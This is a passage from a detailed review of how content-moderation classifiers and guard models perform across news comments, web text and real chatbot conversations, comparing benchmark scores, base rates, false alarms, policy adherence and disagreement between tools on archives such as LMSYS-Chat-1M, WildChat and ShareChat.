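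HarmFormer's F1 is 0.73, compared with 0.66 for both Perspective and Llama Guard. Its lead over Llama Guard shrinks to 0.03 when Llama Guard is given the set's categories. Its lead over Perspective depends on how common harmful texts are. HarmFormer detects many more of them but also flags about a fifth of the harmless texts, and when harmless texts are far more common, these false positives lower its F1 more than the extra detections raise it. If 7.1% of the texts were harmful, Perspective would have the highest F1 in the table.

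The last column shows that the ranking on this set is weak evidence of which tool would be best on ordinary traffic, even if only the base rate changed. The column doesn't predict F1 on chat. Perspective's actual F1 on ToxicChat was 0.05 at its recommended threshold, because its recall there was far below 0.55.

HarmFormer's drop from 0.85 on web pages to 0.73 does not measure the effect of domain shift, because the first score is against GPT-4o's labels and the second is against human labels. The share of harmful texts may also differ. A fairer comparison is with TTP, the annotator model HarmFormer learned from, on the same 1,680 texts. HarmFormer scores seven points lower, a gap that combines what it lost in copying TTP with what it lost in moving from web pages to short texts.

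The set also has no categories for fraud, other illegal activity or disinformation, the harms that distinguish HarmFormer from older classifiers, so HarmFormer gets no credit for recognising them. If HarmFormer flagged a text for one of these harms and the text's OpenAI label was harmless, the test would count a false alarm. This may explain part of HarmFormer's low precision.

### What corpus filters remove by mistake

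Stranisci and Hardmeier compared filters by what they remove from ordinary web text. They also surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and datasets and found that many developers disclose little about filtering. Reports on ten of the models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, mentioned no filter for harmful text.

They then ran seven filters on five samples of about 103,000 documents each from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. To see whom the filters affected, they looked for sentences or documents that mention people with an entry in Wikidata, a public database that often records a person's gender and origin. They counted about 128,000 mentions per sample. "Post-colonial" in their study covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans. The table gives the percentage of mentions that each harm filter removed.

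| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list used for C4 | 4.2 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Word list based on HateBase | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Classifier trained on Jigsaw comments | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| profanity-check | 0.89 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Perspective | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The Jigsaw classifier and the small open-source classifier profanity-check removed mentions of Western women three to four times as often as mentions of Western men. The difference was negligible for Perspective, which flagged very little at the threshold of 0.8.

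Not all of these removals are mistakes. Stranisci and Hardmeier had no human labels to check them against, and the occupation the filters removed most often among Western women was pornographic actor. A developer who wants to exclude pornography may accept that result. But the removals still leave a corpus in which women appear less often, and a filter can't correct for this because it classifies each text separately.

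The word lists provide clearer examples of harmless text being removed. The five most common matches for the HateBase list include "slave", "of white" and "married to". The rule flags any sentence that contains a listed term, so it would remove a sentence about whom Marie Curie was married to, and in a chat it would flag a user's question about whom she was married to. The most common matches for the C4 list include "dick". The sample consists of sentences about named people, so some of these matches are presumably men called Dick. Arnett and colleagues report that in one collection of historical newspapers, the word "bitch" always referred to a female dog or another animal.

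Some developers use quality filters, which keep pages that resemble a trusted source, and hope that these will also remove toxic text. The results suggest that this can backfire. A filter trained to select text like Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences but about 90% of those that the harm filters had flagged. A filter trained on pages that Reddit users had recommended kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of the flagged ones. Filtering therefore increased the share of flagged sentences in both cases, by about a quarter in the second.

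The harm filters also often flag different sentences. Profanity-check flagged 2,155 and the Jigsaw classifier flagged 2,649, but only about 950 sentences were on both lists. Perspective, which had the strictest threshold, flagged just 459, and profanity-check had flagged 90% of those too. Developers who used different filters to remove toxic text from the same web pages could therefore end up with noticeably different collections, and researchers who used them to count harmful messages in the same chat archive might find similar totals in largely different messages.

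## Comparisons of many moderation models across kinds of text

Developers built Celadon and HarmFormer to classify documents, and the models were tested on short messages only later. Guard models, by contrast, are trained on prompts and replies. Yet in comparisons from 2025 and 2026, guard models do not consistently do well on chats and badly on comments. The list of harms a model learned often seems to matter as much as the texts it learned from.

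### What a guard model reads

A comment classifier typically takes in one text and returns a score, while a guard model takes in a prompt template filled in with the conversation. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison made with the chip company NVIDIA, prints several of these templates. The template for NVIDIA's own Llama 3.1 Nemotron Safety Guard states the task, lists 23 categories of harm and then gives the conversation. It instructs the model to give one verdict on the user's message, another on the assistant's reply, and the names of any violated categories. The model writes its answer as text, and a program reads "safe" or "unsafe" from it.

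WildGuard, from the research institute AI2, classifies whether a request is harmful, whether the reply is a refusal, and whether the reply is harmful. The refusal label addresses the problem that refusals and compliant replies can use the same words. OpenAI's moderation service scores inputs and outputs separately, but its guide, *Moderation*, warns that a refusal can still trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content.

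Some guard models also accept a new policy, a written description of what to flag, each time they run. *DynaGuard* (2025) describes a guard model for policies that users write. Its training data contains 40,000 policies, each with simulated chatbot conversations that follow or break it. For example, an operator could write a rule that forbids a shopping assistant to discuss competitors' prices, which no general list of harms includes.

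### The same models on comments and on prompts

*No One Model Catches Every Harm* (August 2026) compares 53 models on 11 datasets in four categories. It concludes that moderating implicit hate (hostility without slurs or open insults) and real conversations remains largely unsolved. *GuardSet-X* (2025) tested 19 guard models and also found uneven performance. Each model was stronger in some fields of application than in others, but fairly consistent within a field.

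The best figures for directly comparing comments with prompts come from Zhang, Peng and Loftin's *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026). They used the same procedure to run four general-purpose language models on 20,000 news comments from Civil Comments and 5,000 prompts from ToxicChat, and merged each dataset's harm labels into a single "unsafe" label.

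| Model | F1, comments | F1, prompts | Recall, comments | Recall, prompts | Harmless comments flagged (%) | Harmless prompts flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 38 | 6 or 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 40 | 3 or 9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 49 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 58 | 6 |

The last two columns are calculated from the published scores, assuming that half of the comments and 7.1% of the prompts are harmful. Two cells have two values because the published accuracy and F1 imply different rates. For GPT-5.2 on ToxicChat, the three published scores would be consistent with each other only if about 21% of the prompts were toxic, so at least one score is probably wrong.

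Three of the four models have a higher F1 on comments than on prompts, but their recall is about the same on both, and they flag harmless comments several times as often as harmless prompts. Their F1 is higher on comments because a larger share of the comments are harmful. If only 7.1% of the comments were harmful, as in ToxicChat, and the models made errors at the same rates, their F1 on comments would fall to between 0.18 and 0.27.

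About half the comments in Zhang and colleagues' sample are labeled harmful, which is odd because they write that they kept the original mix of labels, and Borkan and colleagues found that 8% of Civil Comments posts were toxic. The sample may not have the mix they describe, or they may have counted a comment as harmful when only a few raters objected to it. In the second case, hardly anyone would have objected to the comments labeled harmless, so the false alarms would be harder to excuse.

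The false-alarm rates probably differ because the harmless texts in the two sets differ. Most people who tried the Vicuna demo asked for code, facts or stories, while harmless comments under a news article include a lot of sarcasm and argument. A false-positive rate measured on comments may therefore overestimate the rate for a general assistant, but it could be about right for a companion chatbot whose users tell it about their quarrels.

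Zhang and colleagues also tested the models on X-Sensitive, a set of social-media posts about subjects such as drugs, sex and self-harm, and on the OpenAI Moderation set. Gemini's F1 was 0.84 on X-Sensitive and 0.76 on the OpenAI set, with recall of at least 94% on both. General-purpose models therefore miss few harmful texts of any of these kinds. Their recall is far higher than the 2.7% that Perspective had on ToxicChat at its recommended threshold, even though none of the four general-purpose models is the newest from its developer.

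Hate-speech classifiers are perhaps the most likely to transfer from comments to chats, because a hateful sentence can look much the same in both. *HateBench* partly supports this. It tests eight hate-speech detectors on 7,838 texts that six language models wrote about 34 identity groups, and finds the detectors generally effective, though less so on text from newer versions of the models. But detectors that are effective on average can still disagree about individual texts. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes compare seven systems, including Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and find that the choice of system largely determines whether a text counts as hate speech.

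### Guard models on web text

Chat guard models can also miss toxic text from outside chat. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 open models on 79,331 texts. Of these, 67,521 were web texts from RealToxicityPrompts, 11,553 were chatbot exchanges from BeaverTails, which people had labelled for harm, and 257 were harmful requests from two other datasets.

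The five guard models with the highest overall recall found 86% to 95% of the harmful BeaverTails texts, but only 62% to 80% of the harmful web texts. WildGuard's recall, for example, fell from 93% to 67%.

A web text counts as "harmful" here if Perspective scored it above 0.5 for at least one kind of toxicity, so a miss means that a chat guard disagreed with a comment classifier. Many of these disagreements are about borderline cases. Harsh and colleagues repeated the test with other cut-offs, and their figures imply that more than three quarters of the web texts scored within 0.2 of that threshold. But even among the clearer cases, which Perspective scored above 0.7, the same five guards missed about 11% to 27%.

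The table shows recall (in per cent) by type of harm for three guard models and for EthicalEye, a much smaller binary classifier.

| Model | Violence | Suicide and self-harm | Harassment | Profanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Safety | 96 | 93 | 76 | 85 |
| WildGuard | 97 | 96 | 70 | 56 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 81 | 82 | 19 | 12 |
| EthicalEye | 19 | 42 | 90 | 92 |

EthicalEye finds nine in ten of the texts with swearing or harassment but fewer than one in five of the violent ones. Llama Guard does nearly the reverse, so an operator who switched from one to the other would catch some harmful texts the old model missed, but miss others it caught.

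Llama Guard misses 19% of the harms that Harsh and colleagues call explicit and 83% of those they call implicit, which leads them to suggest that it relies on matching keywords. But it also misses 88% of the texts that contain swear words, which are about the easiest keywords to match. More likely, Llama Guard learned not to treat swearing as unsafe. NVIDIA's list for Nemotron has separate categories for profanity and harassment, and Nemotron finds 85% of the profanity. For a chatbot operator who doesn't mind swearing, Llama Guard's 12% detection rate for profanity isn't a failure.

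The table doesn't fully separate the type of harm from the type of text, because the profanity and harassment examples come mainly from web text and the self-harm examples come only from BeaverTails. A guard model might miss harassment on the web because its policy doesn't cover it, or because it learned to detect harassment mainly in the form of requests.

A model that specialises in one harm may still detect that harm poorly. MetaHateBERT, a small model made to detect hate speech, had the lowest recall of all 14 models. Harsh and colleagues say that it fails to generalise to other harms, but it also found only 20% of the hate speech, while Qwen Guard, a general guard model, found 89%.

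Recall also means little without the false alarm rate. All the harmless texts in this benchmark come from RealToxicityPrompts, and the published precision scores imply that Qwen Guard flagged 46% of them, WildGuard 33% and Llama Guard 11%. Harsh and colleagues rank the models by recall because they consider a miss worse than a false alarm. Qwen Guard comes first, but only because they count its middle label, "controversial", as unsafe. Counting that label as safe would lower the model's recall from 84% to 47%, raise its precision from 69% to 89%, and put it in tenth place.

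### A written policy instead of a training domain

One could argue that the training domain no longer matters much. A comment classifier has to learn both how to read and what counts as harm from its labelled comments. A large language model has already been trained on comments, web pages, books and conversations, so it should be able to handle an unfamiliar kind of text. If it can also follow written rules, the operator can define harm for it directly. Moving from comments to chats would then mean rewriting a page of policy instead of collecting thousands of new labels.

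OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is the clearest test of this idea. It has 20-billion and 120-billion-parameter versions, and it reasons step by step from whatever policy it receives before labeling text. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) tests it on two public datasets, using OpenAI's internal policies for the OpenAI Moderation set and a short hand-written prompt for ToxicChat.

| Model | F1, OpenAI Moderation (%) | F1, ToxicChat (%) |
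|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b, without the extra training | 78.7 | 75.9 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 79.8 | 81.0 |

These are strong results for models working from written instructions. LR-Guard, an 8-billion-parameter model, reached 83.7% on ToxicChat after training on ToxicChat's own prompts, but only about 70% after training on other chat data. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model closes most of that gap when given a policy. Even gpt-oss-20b, which has no moderation-specific training, scores 75.9%, so most of the ability seems to come from the general model. The comparison is rough because the test set-ups differed and ToxicChat had been public for two years by then.

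OpenAI's report says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, and recommends considering a dedicated classifier for more complex risks. It adds that running the gpt-oss-safeguard models on all content is slow and expensive. In its own similar system, OpenAI first uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content to send to the model that reads the policy, so harmful content that those classifiers miss may never reach that model.

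In a harder internal test, OpenAI gives the model several policies at once and counts an answer as correct only if every label is right. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for gpt-5-thinking. Accuracy on a single policy is higher than these scores. For example, a model that was right 93% of the time on each of ten policies, with independent errors, would get all ten right about 48% of the time. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies it used, so the exact figure is unknown.

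The argument also assumes that a model applies the rule it is given rather than a general notion of harm. Zhang and colleagues tested this by giving a model the same text under three rules, which prohibited offensive wording, harmful intent, and usable instructions for causing harm. Asking how to kill a person and get away with it breaks the rule about intent but not the rule about instructions, because the question contains none. Llama 3.1 flagged the question under both of those rules.

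When the rules about intent and instructions required different verdicts, the four models got both verdicts right between 6% and 53% of the time, depending on the model and the dataset. Tossing a coin for each verdict would get both right 25% of the time. Giving the same verdict under both rules would always get one wrong, and the low scores suggest that the models often did this.

The worst scores were on ToxicChat, at 6% to 17%, but the labels used for this test look unreliable. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate each text on six scales, such as offensive wording and procedural detail, and turned the ratings into labels with fixed thresholds. On ToxicChat, Gemini's accuracy under the intent rule was 55% and its recall was 16%. Those figures imply that the procedure labelled at least 43% of the prompts as harmful in intent, unless Gemini did worse than chance. Human annotators had found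 only about 7% of ToxicChat prompts toxic.

One of the six scales measures approval or "directive pressure", and a request to a chatbot is a directive almost by definition. A rule designed for posts may therefore have mislabeled requests. The majority of five annotators agreed with the intent labels on 84% of 200 examples drawn from all four datasets, but this doesn't rule out a problem specific to ToxicChat. The general finding doesn't depend on ToxicChat, because the models also did poorly on the other three datasets, scoring no higher than 53%.

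*BARRED*, which proposes a way to train classifiers for custom policies, makes the related criticism that prompting a language model with a policy gives inconsistent results on borderline cases. These are also the cases where the policy's wording matters most.

Even a model that followed its policy perfectly could score badly if the policy conflicted with the gold labels. Artificial Analysis wrote one broad safety policy for gpt-oss-safeguard and used it on three datasets. The policy includes a request for a steamy romance scene between two consenting adults as an example of a safe request. If ToxicChat's annotators labeled such a request toxic, a model that followed the policy would be marked wrong.

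Harsh and colleagues report a recall of 25% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, the second lowest of their 14 models. A policy that permits swearing could explain why the model found only 9% of the profanity. A sensible policy is less likely to explain why it found only 37% of the violence, when WildGuard found 97%. Harsh and colleagues may have set the model up badly, but an operator could make the same mistake. An operator who uses a written policy does not need labelled training data, but still needs labelled chats to check whether the policy works.

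### Overfitting to the training policies

Many guard models fall between the two approaches. They receive a list of harm categories as part of their input, and an operator can edit this list to try to change what they flag. But Liu, Baldini and colleagues (2026) report in *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training* that fine-tuned guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma overfit the policies they were trained on and so adapt poorly to new ones.

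If every training example comes with the same 14 categories, the model can get every label right by memorising what those categories cover, and nothing in the training rewards it for using the list. It may then go on flagging the request for an unfriendly village newsletter after an operator deletes the harassment category, and may still miss the answer about heart tablets after the operator adds a category for unsafe medical advice.

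A test on posts from the social network Bluesky fits this explanation. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) compares Llama Guard 4 with Llama 4 Scout, the general model it is based on. Llama Guard did substantially worse on all four parts of the benchmark when it used its own categories, and it still did worse on all four when given Bluesky's policy. Overfitting may not be the only cause, because Llama Guard 4 is also a cut-down version of Llama 4 and could have lost some general ability. Safety models designed to adapt to a policy had high recall on the same posts but flagged too many harmless ones.

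Liu, Baldini and colleagues propose fixing this with Augmented Policy Training, which varies the policies during training so that the model has to read them. A model with 1 billion parameters trained this way did as well as or better than existing guard models with 8 billion on policies it had not seen. That is a substantial gain, but the larger models also differed in their training data, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of the method alone.

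*Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) reports the same weakness and adds that guard models tend to be overly cautious under unfamiliar policies. It also describes a way to vary the policies used in training. For each training example, the method randomly removes some categories from the policy and may insert others. It then works out a new label from the categories that the text violates, without further annotation. For example, if the newsletter request violates only the harassment category and the method removes that category, the correct label should change to safe. Because the correct label changes while the text stays the same, the model can succeed only by using the policy.

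This works only if the original labels record which categories a text violates. Most comment datasets have a few labels, such as toxicity, insult and threat, and none for fraud or medical advice. Removing categories from such a dataset could teach a model to ignore insults when the policy permits them, but not to recognise a request for a fake bank message.

Guard models can also overfit to the format of their input. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) rewrote each of 1,000 examples from public safety datasets in several forms, including a single prompt, a longer conversation and a log of an AI agent using tools. They then trained the smallest version of Qwen3Guard, which has 0.6 billion parameters, to give the same verdict on every form of the same example.

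On three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats or policies, this raised F1 by an average of 45 points. The gains ranged from 18 points on DynaGuard's benchmark to 61 on another test of policy violations. On ordinary prompts and replies, F1 fell by only 0.35 points on average. The original model did well on prompts and replies but failed on many unfamiliar cases that a small amount of extra training could fix. Every public guard model that Pham and colleagues tested had a calibration error above 30 points on at least one unfamiliar benchmark, so a guard's confidence is a poor indicator of when it is likely to be wrong on unfamiliar material.

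### What an average score leaves out

Most comparisons rank models by a single average, and such rankings are hard to interpret. *RealGuard* (2026) tests guard models on five sets of chatbot replies using the same procedure. The table gives F1 in per cent for three of the sets, the published average weighted by set size, and the unweighted average of all five.

| Model | SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | XSTest replies | Weighted average | Simple average |
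|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roblox Guard 1.0 | 70.5 | 87.6 | 86.9 | 81.4 | 82.1 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 66.7 | 86.2 | 89.2 | 79.2 | 80.8 |
| WildGuard | 64.1 | 84.1 | 94.7 | 77.9 | 80.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 44.9 | 67.7 | 90.4 | 65.1 | 71.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 43.7 | 69.8 | 89.0 | 64.4 | 70.2 |

Llama Guard 3 scores 90% on one set of chatbot replies and 45% on another, so a good score on one chat dataset doesn't guarantee a good score on another. The gap is about as large as the one between training on Jigsaw comments and training on ToxicChat, but it doesn't measure domain shift alone, because the two sets of replies differ in their base rates and definitions of harm.

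The choice of average can also change how models rank. WildGuard is 1.4 points behind Qwen3Guard when larger datasets count for more, but very slightly ahead when all five count equally. Artificial Analysis weighted its three datasets equally so that ToxicChat, with 5,083 prompts, wouldn't dominate. If the prompts within each dataset also count equally, each of XSTest's 450 prompts counts about eleven times as much as a ToxicChat prompt. XSTest was written by hand to provoke false alarms, while ToxicChat is the only one of the three that consists of real traffic. Artificial Analysis concludes that no single guard model is best, because the right choice depends on how serious a miss or a false alarm would be.

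That comparison also tested the models only on users' prompts, leaving the assistant's reply blank. Its averages therefore don't measure how well the models judge replies, which guard models are also meant to do.

Averages also mix labels that mean different things. *Safety Reconstructed* follows the common practice of converting every label to safe or unsafe, so "harmful", "toxic", "against policy" and "should be refused" all become "unsafe". A model that consistently applies one of these definitions will lose points on datasets that use another, and may get a lower average than a model that loosely fits them all. *Safety-Flag* (2026), which also converts seven benchmarks to a single decision, acknowledges that they define unsafe content differently.

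Base rates in these benchmarks often result from their design. *Safety-Flag* deliberately balances its items. *Safety Reconstructed* keeps only those SafeRLHF prompts that have both a safe and an unsafe reply, so about half of the replies are unsafe. A program that flagged everything would have an F1 of 67% there. If *RealGuard* used the same selection, only Roblox Guard clearly beat that program on F1. On ordinary traffic with a base rate of 1%, the same program would have an F1 of 2%.

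Test sets may also resemble a model's training data. Pham and colleagues drew their 1,000 training cases from WildGuard's data, AEGIS2.0, BeaverTails and ToxicChat, then used test sets from the same four sources to check that the model hadn't forgotten how to judge ordinary prompts and replies. That check is reasonable, and their main results come from other benchmarks, but the scores on those four are a poor guide to performance on a new operator's chats. Islam and Surdeanu's classifier lost 6 to 21 points of F1 when it moved between chat datasets, and an average over familiar test sets leaves out most of that loss.

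## What classifiers report on large collections of real conversations

Unlike benchmarks, archives of real chats usually lack gold labels. Researchers who publish an archive typically run one or two ready-made classifiers over every message and report the share that each one flags. Readers can see how much the classifiers disagree, but not which one is right. Even when two classifiers agree, they can both be making the same mistake.

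### Three archives

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a million conversations with 25 models. They took place between April and August 2023 on a free website where visitors could talk to one model or compare two. OpenAI's moderation service flagged at least one message in 54,427 of the conversations, or 5.4%. Zheng and colleagues expected the true figure to be higher, because they found many potentially harmful conversations that the service had missed. They built a small test from these missed conversations, but it can't be used to estimate how often the service misses harmful content because it includes only known misses.

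WildChat consists of conversations with ChatGPT by people who received free access in return for letting researchers publish their logs. It began with about a million conversations and had 4,743,336 by August 2025, according to the dataset's page, *WildChat 4.8M Full*. A second version, *WildChat-4.8M*, leaves out every conversation flagged by OpenAI's moderation service or by Detoxify, the small open classifier trained on comments, and has 3,199,860 conversations. The two tools together therefore removed about 1.5 million conversations, roughly a third of the archive, and nobody knows how many of those were harmless. The share is so large partly because one flag from either tool, on either side of the conversation, is enough to exclude it.

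*SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collects 142,808 conversations that people chose to publish through the "share" links of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude. They date from April 2023 to October 2025 and contain about 660,000 exchanges in 101 languages. ChatGPT accounts for 72% of the conversations and Claude for less than 1%.

OpenAI's service has scored all three archives, and Yan and colleagues compare the results.

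| Archive | User turns flagged (%) | Assistant turns flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 6.05 | 5.18 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 3.08 | 4.12 |
| ShareChat | 2.9 | 3.2 |

ShareChat's low rates probably reflect how it was collected, since people may not publish conversations that embarrass them. The rates are therefore weak evidence about whether chatbots became safer after 2023.

### Which speaker looks worse

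Yan and colleagues ran Detoxify as well. The table gives the percentage of ShareChat conversations with at least one flagged message from each speaker.

| Platform | User, Detoxify | User, OpenAI | Assistant, Detoxify | Assistant, OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 10.7 | 7.5 | 3.1 | 6.0 |
| Claude | 10.2 | 6.1 | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| Gemini | 10.1 | 7.9 | 2.9 | 6.3 |
| Grok | 11.0 | 7.1 | 5.2 | 8.1 |
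| Perplexity | 3.7 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| All | 9.7 | 6.8 | 3.0 | 5.8 |

Detoxify finds more toxicity among users than OpenAI's service does, and OpenAI's service finds more among assistants. Yan and colleagues write that each pattern holds on four of the five platforms, although their table shows both on all five. When they count single messages, the one exception is Claude's replies, of which Detoxify flagged 6.4% and OpenAI's service 3.1%. Detoxify's 6.4% is about 240 replies in some 45 conversations, so a few long conversations could have produced the exception.

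Whether a chatbot appears to behave worse than its users can depend on the classifier. For Grok, OpenAI's service flags the assistant in more conversations than the user, while Detoxify flags the user about twice as often as the assistant.

Yan and colleagues suggest that the two classifiers are calibrated differently for user and assistant writing. This may be right, but they can't test it because ShareChat has no human toxicity labels. At least four other explanations are worth considering.

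A difference in thresholds can't explain the pattern by itself. If the tools ranked messages identically and only their thresholds differed, the tool with the lower threshold would flag more messages from both speakers. But the threshold does affect the size of the gap. Yan and colleagues used 0.1 for Detoxify, as WildChat's creators had, and flagged about 2.9% of all messages. *sharetrawl*, a larger collection that includes ShareChat's conversations, uses 0.5 and flags 1.69%. If a threshold of 0.5 lowered Detoxify's rate for ShareChat's user turns in the same proportion, from 4.1% to about 2.4%, the rate would fall below the 2.9% from OpenAI's service. This estimate is rough because the two collections differ and the versions of Detoxify may too, but the 0.1 threshold may well be why Detoxify flagged more user turns than OpenAI's service did.

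Differences in language coverage can't explain the whole pattern either. Detoxify scored only the 72.9% of messages in languages it supports. Assuming OpenAI's service scored every message, its rate for replies in the supported languages would match Detoxify's 1.6% only if it flagged 7.5% of replies in the other languages. But its rate for user turns in the supported languages would come close to Detoxify's 4.1% only if it flagged almost no user turns in the other languages, and it is very unlikely that it did both.

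Reply length is a more plausible explanation. Replies in ShareChat average 1,115 tokens, and user turns average 135. The language models that Detoxify is built on accept at most 512 tokens, so unless Yan and colleagues split the longer replies, Detoxify didn't process the end of many of them. It would miss a story that turns violent on its second page. This would lower Detoxify's count for assistants without affecting most user turns.

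The categories each tool covers are probably at least as important. Detoxify scores text for rudeness, insults, threats, obscenity and attacks on identity. OpenAI's service also covers sexual content, violence and self-harm, and 62% of the conversations it flagged in LMSYS-Chat-1M were flagged for sexual content. A modern assistant seldom insults anyone, but it may write an erotic or violent scene on request. Detoxify's scores fit this explanation, since replies have a lower average toxicity score than user turns (0.017 against 0.025) but a slightly higher average obscenity score (0.014 against 0.011).

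A single category can account for most of what a classifier flags. In *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran three tools on 258 transcripts of counselling between people. Llama Guard 3 flagged 28%, OpenAI's service 2% and Google's ShieldGemma 1%. About 90% of Llama Guard's flags came from its "Specialized Advice" category, which covers medical, legal and financial advice. Without that category, its rate would be about 3%, close to the other two. The results were similar for real chats in the *sharetrawl* collection, where a cheap language model screened whole conversations for a broad list of harms and Claude Opus 4.8 judged those that the first model picked out. Of the conversations flagged this way, 84% were flagged for misinformation, which neither Detoxify nor OpenAI's service covers.

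A breakdown of OpenAI's flags by category and speaker would help separate these explanations. If most of the extra flags on replies were for sexual content or violence, category coverage would explain much of the pattern, and we would have less reason to think either tool is miscalibrated.

### How often two tools flag the same message

Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, checked whether two tools flag the same messages, which totals alone don't show. They used the 1,498,473 user turns in the English part of LMSYS-Chat-1M to compare OpenAI's flags for harassment and hate with matches to a list of word patterns meant to catch insults, threats and pressure aimed at the assistant. The "neither" and "only one" cells below follow from their totals.

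| | OpenAI flagged | OpenAI did not flag |
|---|---|---|
| Word patterns flagged | 3,240 | 28,515 |
| Word patterns did not flag | 13,244 | 1,453,474 |

The tools give the same answer for 97.2% of messages, but chance alone would produce 96.8% agreement because nearly all messages are unflagged. Cohen's kappa is therefore (0.972 − 0.968) / (1 − 0.968), or about 0.12. Of the 44,999 messages that at least one tool flagged, both tools flagged only 7%. This is still about nine times the overlap that chance would produce, so the two tools do detect something in common.

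Zeng and colleagues then had Claude Opus 4.8 judge a sample of flagged messages. Among those that only OpenAI's service had flagged, 8.1% were hostile to the assistant. Most of the others asked the assistant to write something toxic, such as a racist joke. These flags were arguably correct, since OpenAI's service is meant to detect toxic content whoever the target is, but they would be errors in a count of abuse aimed at chatbots.

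The judge accepted 39.5% of the messages that only the word patterns had flagged, after weighting by category, and 35.0% of those that both tools had flagged. The expected number of genuine cases is

28,515 × 0.395 + 3,240 × 0.350 + 13,244 × 0.081 ≈ 13,470,

or 0.90% of all user turns, compared with the 3.00% that at least one tool flagged. Agreement between the tools did not make a flag more trustworthy than a flag from the word patterns alone, although the judge applied slightly different rules to the two groups, so their percentages aren't strictly comparable.

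The 0.90% covers only what the tools found. One of the researchers read 29 messages that neither tool had flagged and found mistreatment in four. The 29 messages came from the start of the archive and three of the four cases were standard templates, so the sample can't support an estimate of the total. If the same rate did hold across the archive, the unflagged messages would contain around 200,000 more cases, roughly fifteen times the number found. Checking only flagged messages therefore leaves the total very uncertain.

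### Text that comment datasets rarely contain

Part of the difficulty is that chats contain kinds of writing that are rare in comments under news articles. Researchers have measured classifiers' error rates on only some of these kinds.

Assistant prose is the best documented. *Legilimens* (2024) gives miss rates for several tools on Jigsaw's comments and on chatbot replies from BeaverTails.

| Tool | Harmful comments missed (%) | Harmful replies missed (%) |
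|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 81 |
| Perspective | 41 | 91 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 92 | 36 |

The tools that do best on comments miss most of the harmful replies, while Llama Guard catches most of them but does worse on comments. If errors on ShareChat were similar, the rates it reports for assistants would be far too low with either tool. But BeaverTails labels many harms that Perspective was never meant to detect, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of style or length. There appear to be no published error rates by reply length.

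Classifiers can mislabel refusals that repeat the words of the request. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) tested a version of Llama Guard on replies to 50 harmful instructions, and the model correctly identified 84% of the refusals. With so few replies, the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower. Real replies are often mixed. The labelling rules in *WildGuard* (2024) count a reply as compliance if it refuses and then answers anyway, and as a refusal if it helps with only part of a request. No one seems to have measured how often Detoxify or OpenAI's service flags refusals in ordinary traffic.

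Refusals could also affect ShareChat's finding that, on ChatGPT, the average Detoxify score of a user's messages has a rank correlation of 0.66 with the average score of the replies. The assistant may be adopting the user's tone, but polite refusals to discuss the user's obscenities would produce some of the same correlation.

Researchers have reported many false alarms on fiction and games but few error rates. *Clio* (2024) describes a system Anthropic uses to group conversations by topic. Using it, the company found that its safety classifiers often flagged combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons creatures and harmless requests for résumé help. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) cites an audit in which OpenAI's moderation system flagged a substantial portion of television show synopses. A person who uses a chatbot to plan a crime drama may therefore be counted as a source of violent content.

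Zeng and colleagues come closest to measuring classifier errors on quoted and translated text. Their judge rejected a flag if the hostile words were in a quotation, a story, code or a text to translate, or if they were aimed at someone other than the assistant. It accepted only 11.5% of the profanity flags and 1 of 76 flags for identity hate. These figures combine all the reasons for rejection, so they don't give an error rate for quotation or translation alone. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) explains that quotation is a problem because people who argue against a hateful statement often have to repeat it. A user who pastes in an abusive email and asks for a calm reply also repeats someone else's hostile words.

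Harm that develops over several turns is the hardest to count, because many tools don't read more than one turn at a time. OpenAI's flags in LMSYS-Chat-1M apply to each message in isolation. *RealHarm* (2025) lists two commercial services, from Lakera and Mistral, that look only at the last turn. Neither approach would show that the reply "Yes, that should be fine" was about stopping heart tablets. There seems to be no published figure for how much of this harm the tools miss in real logs.

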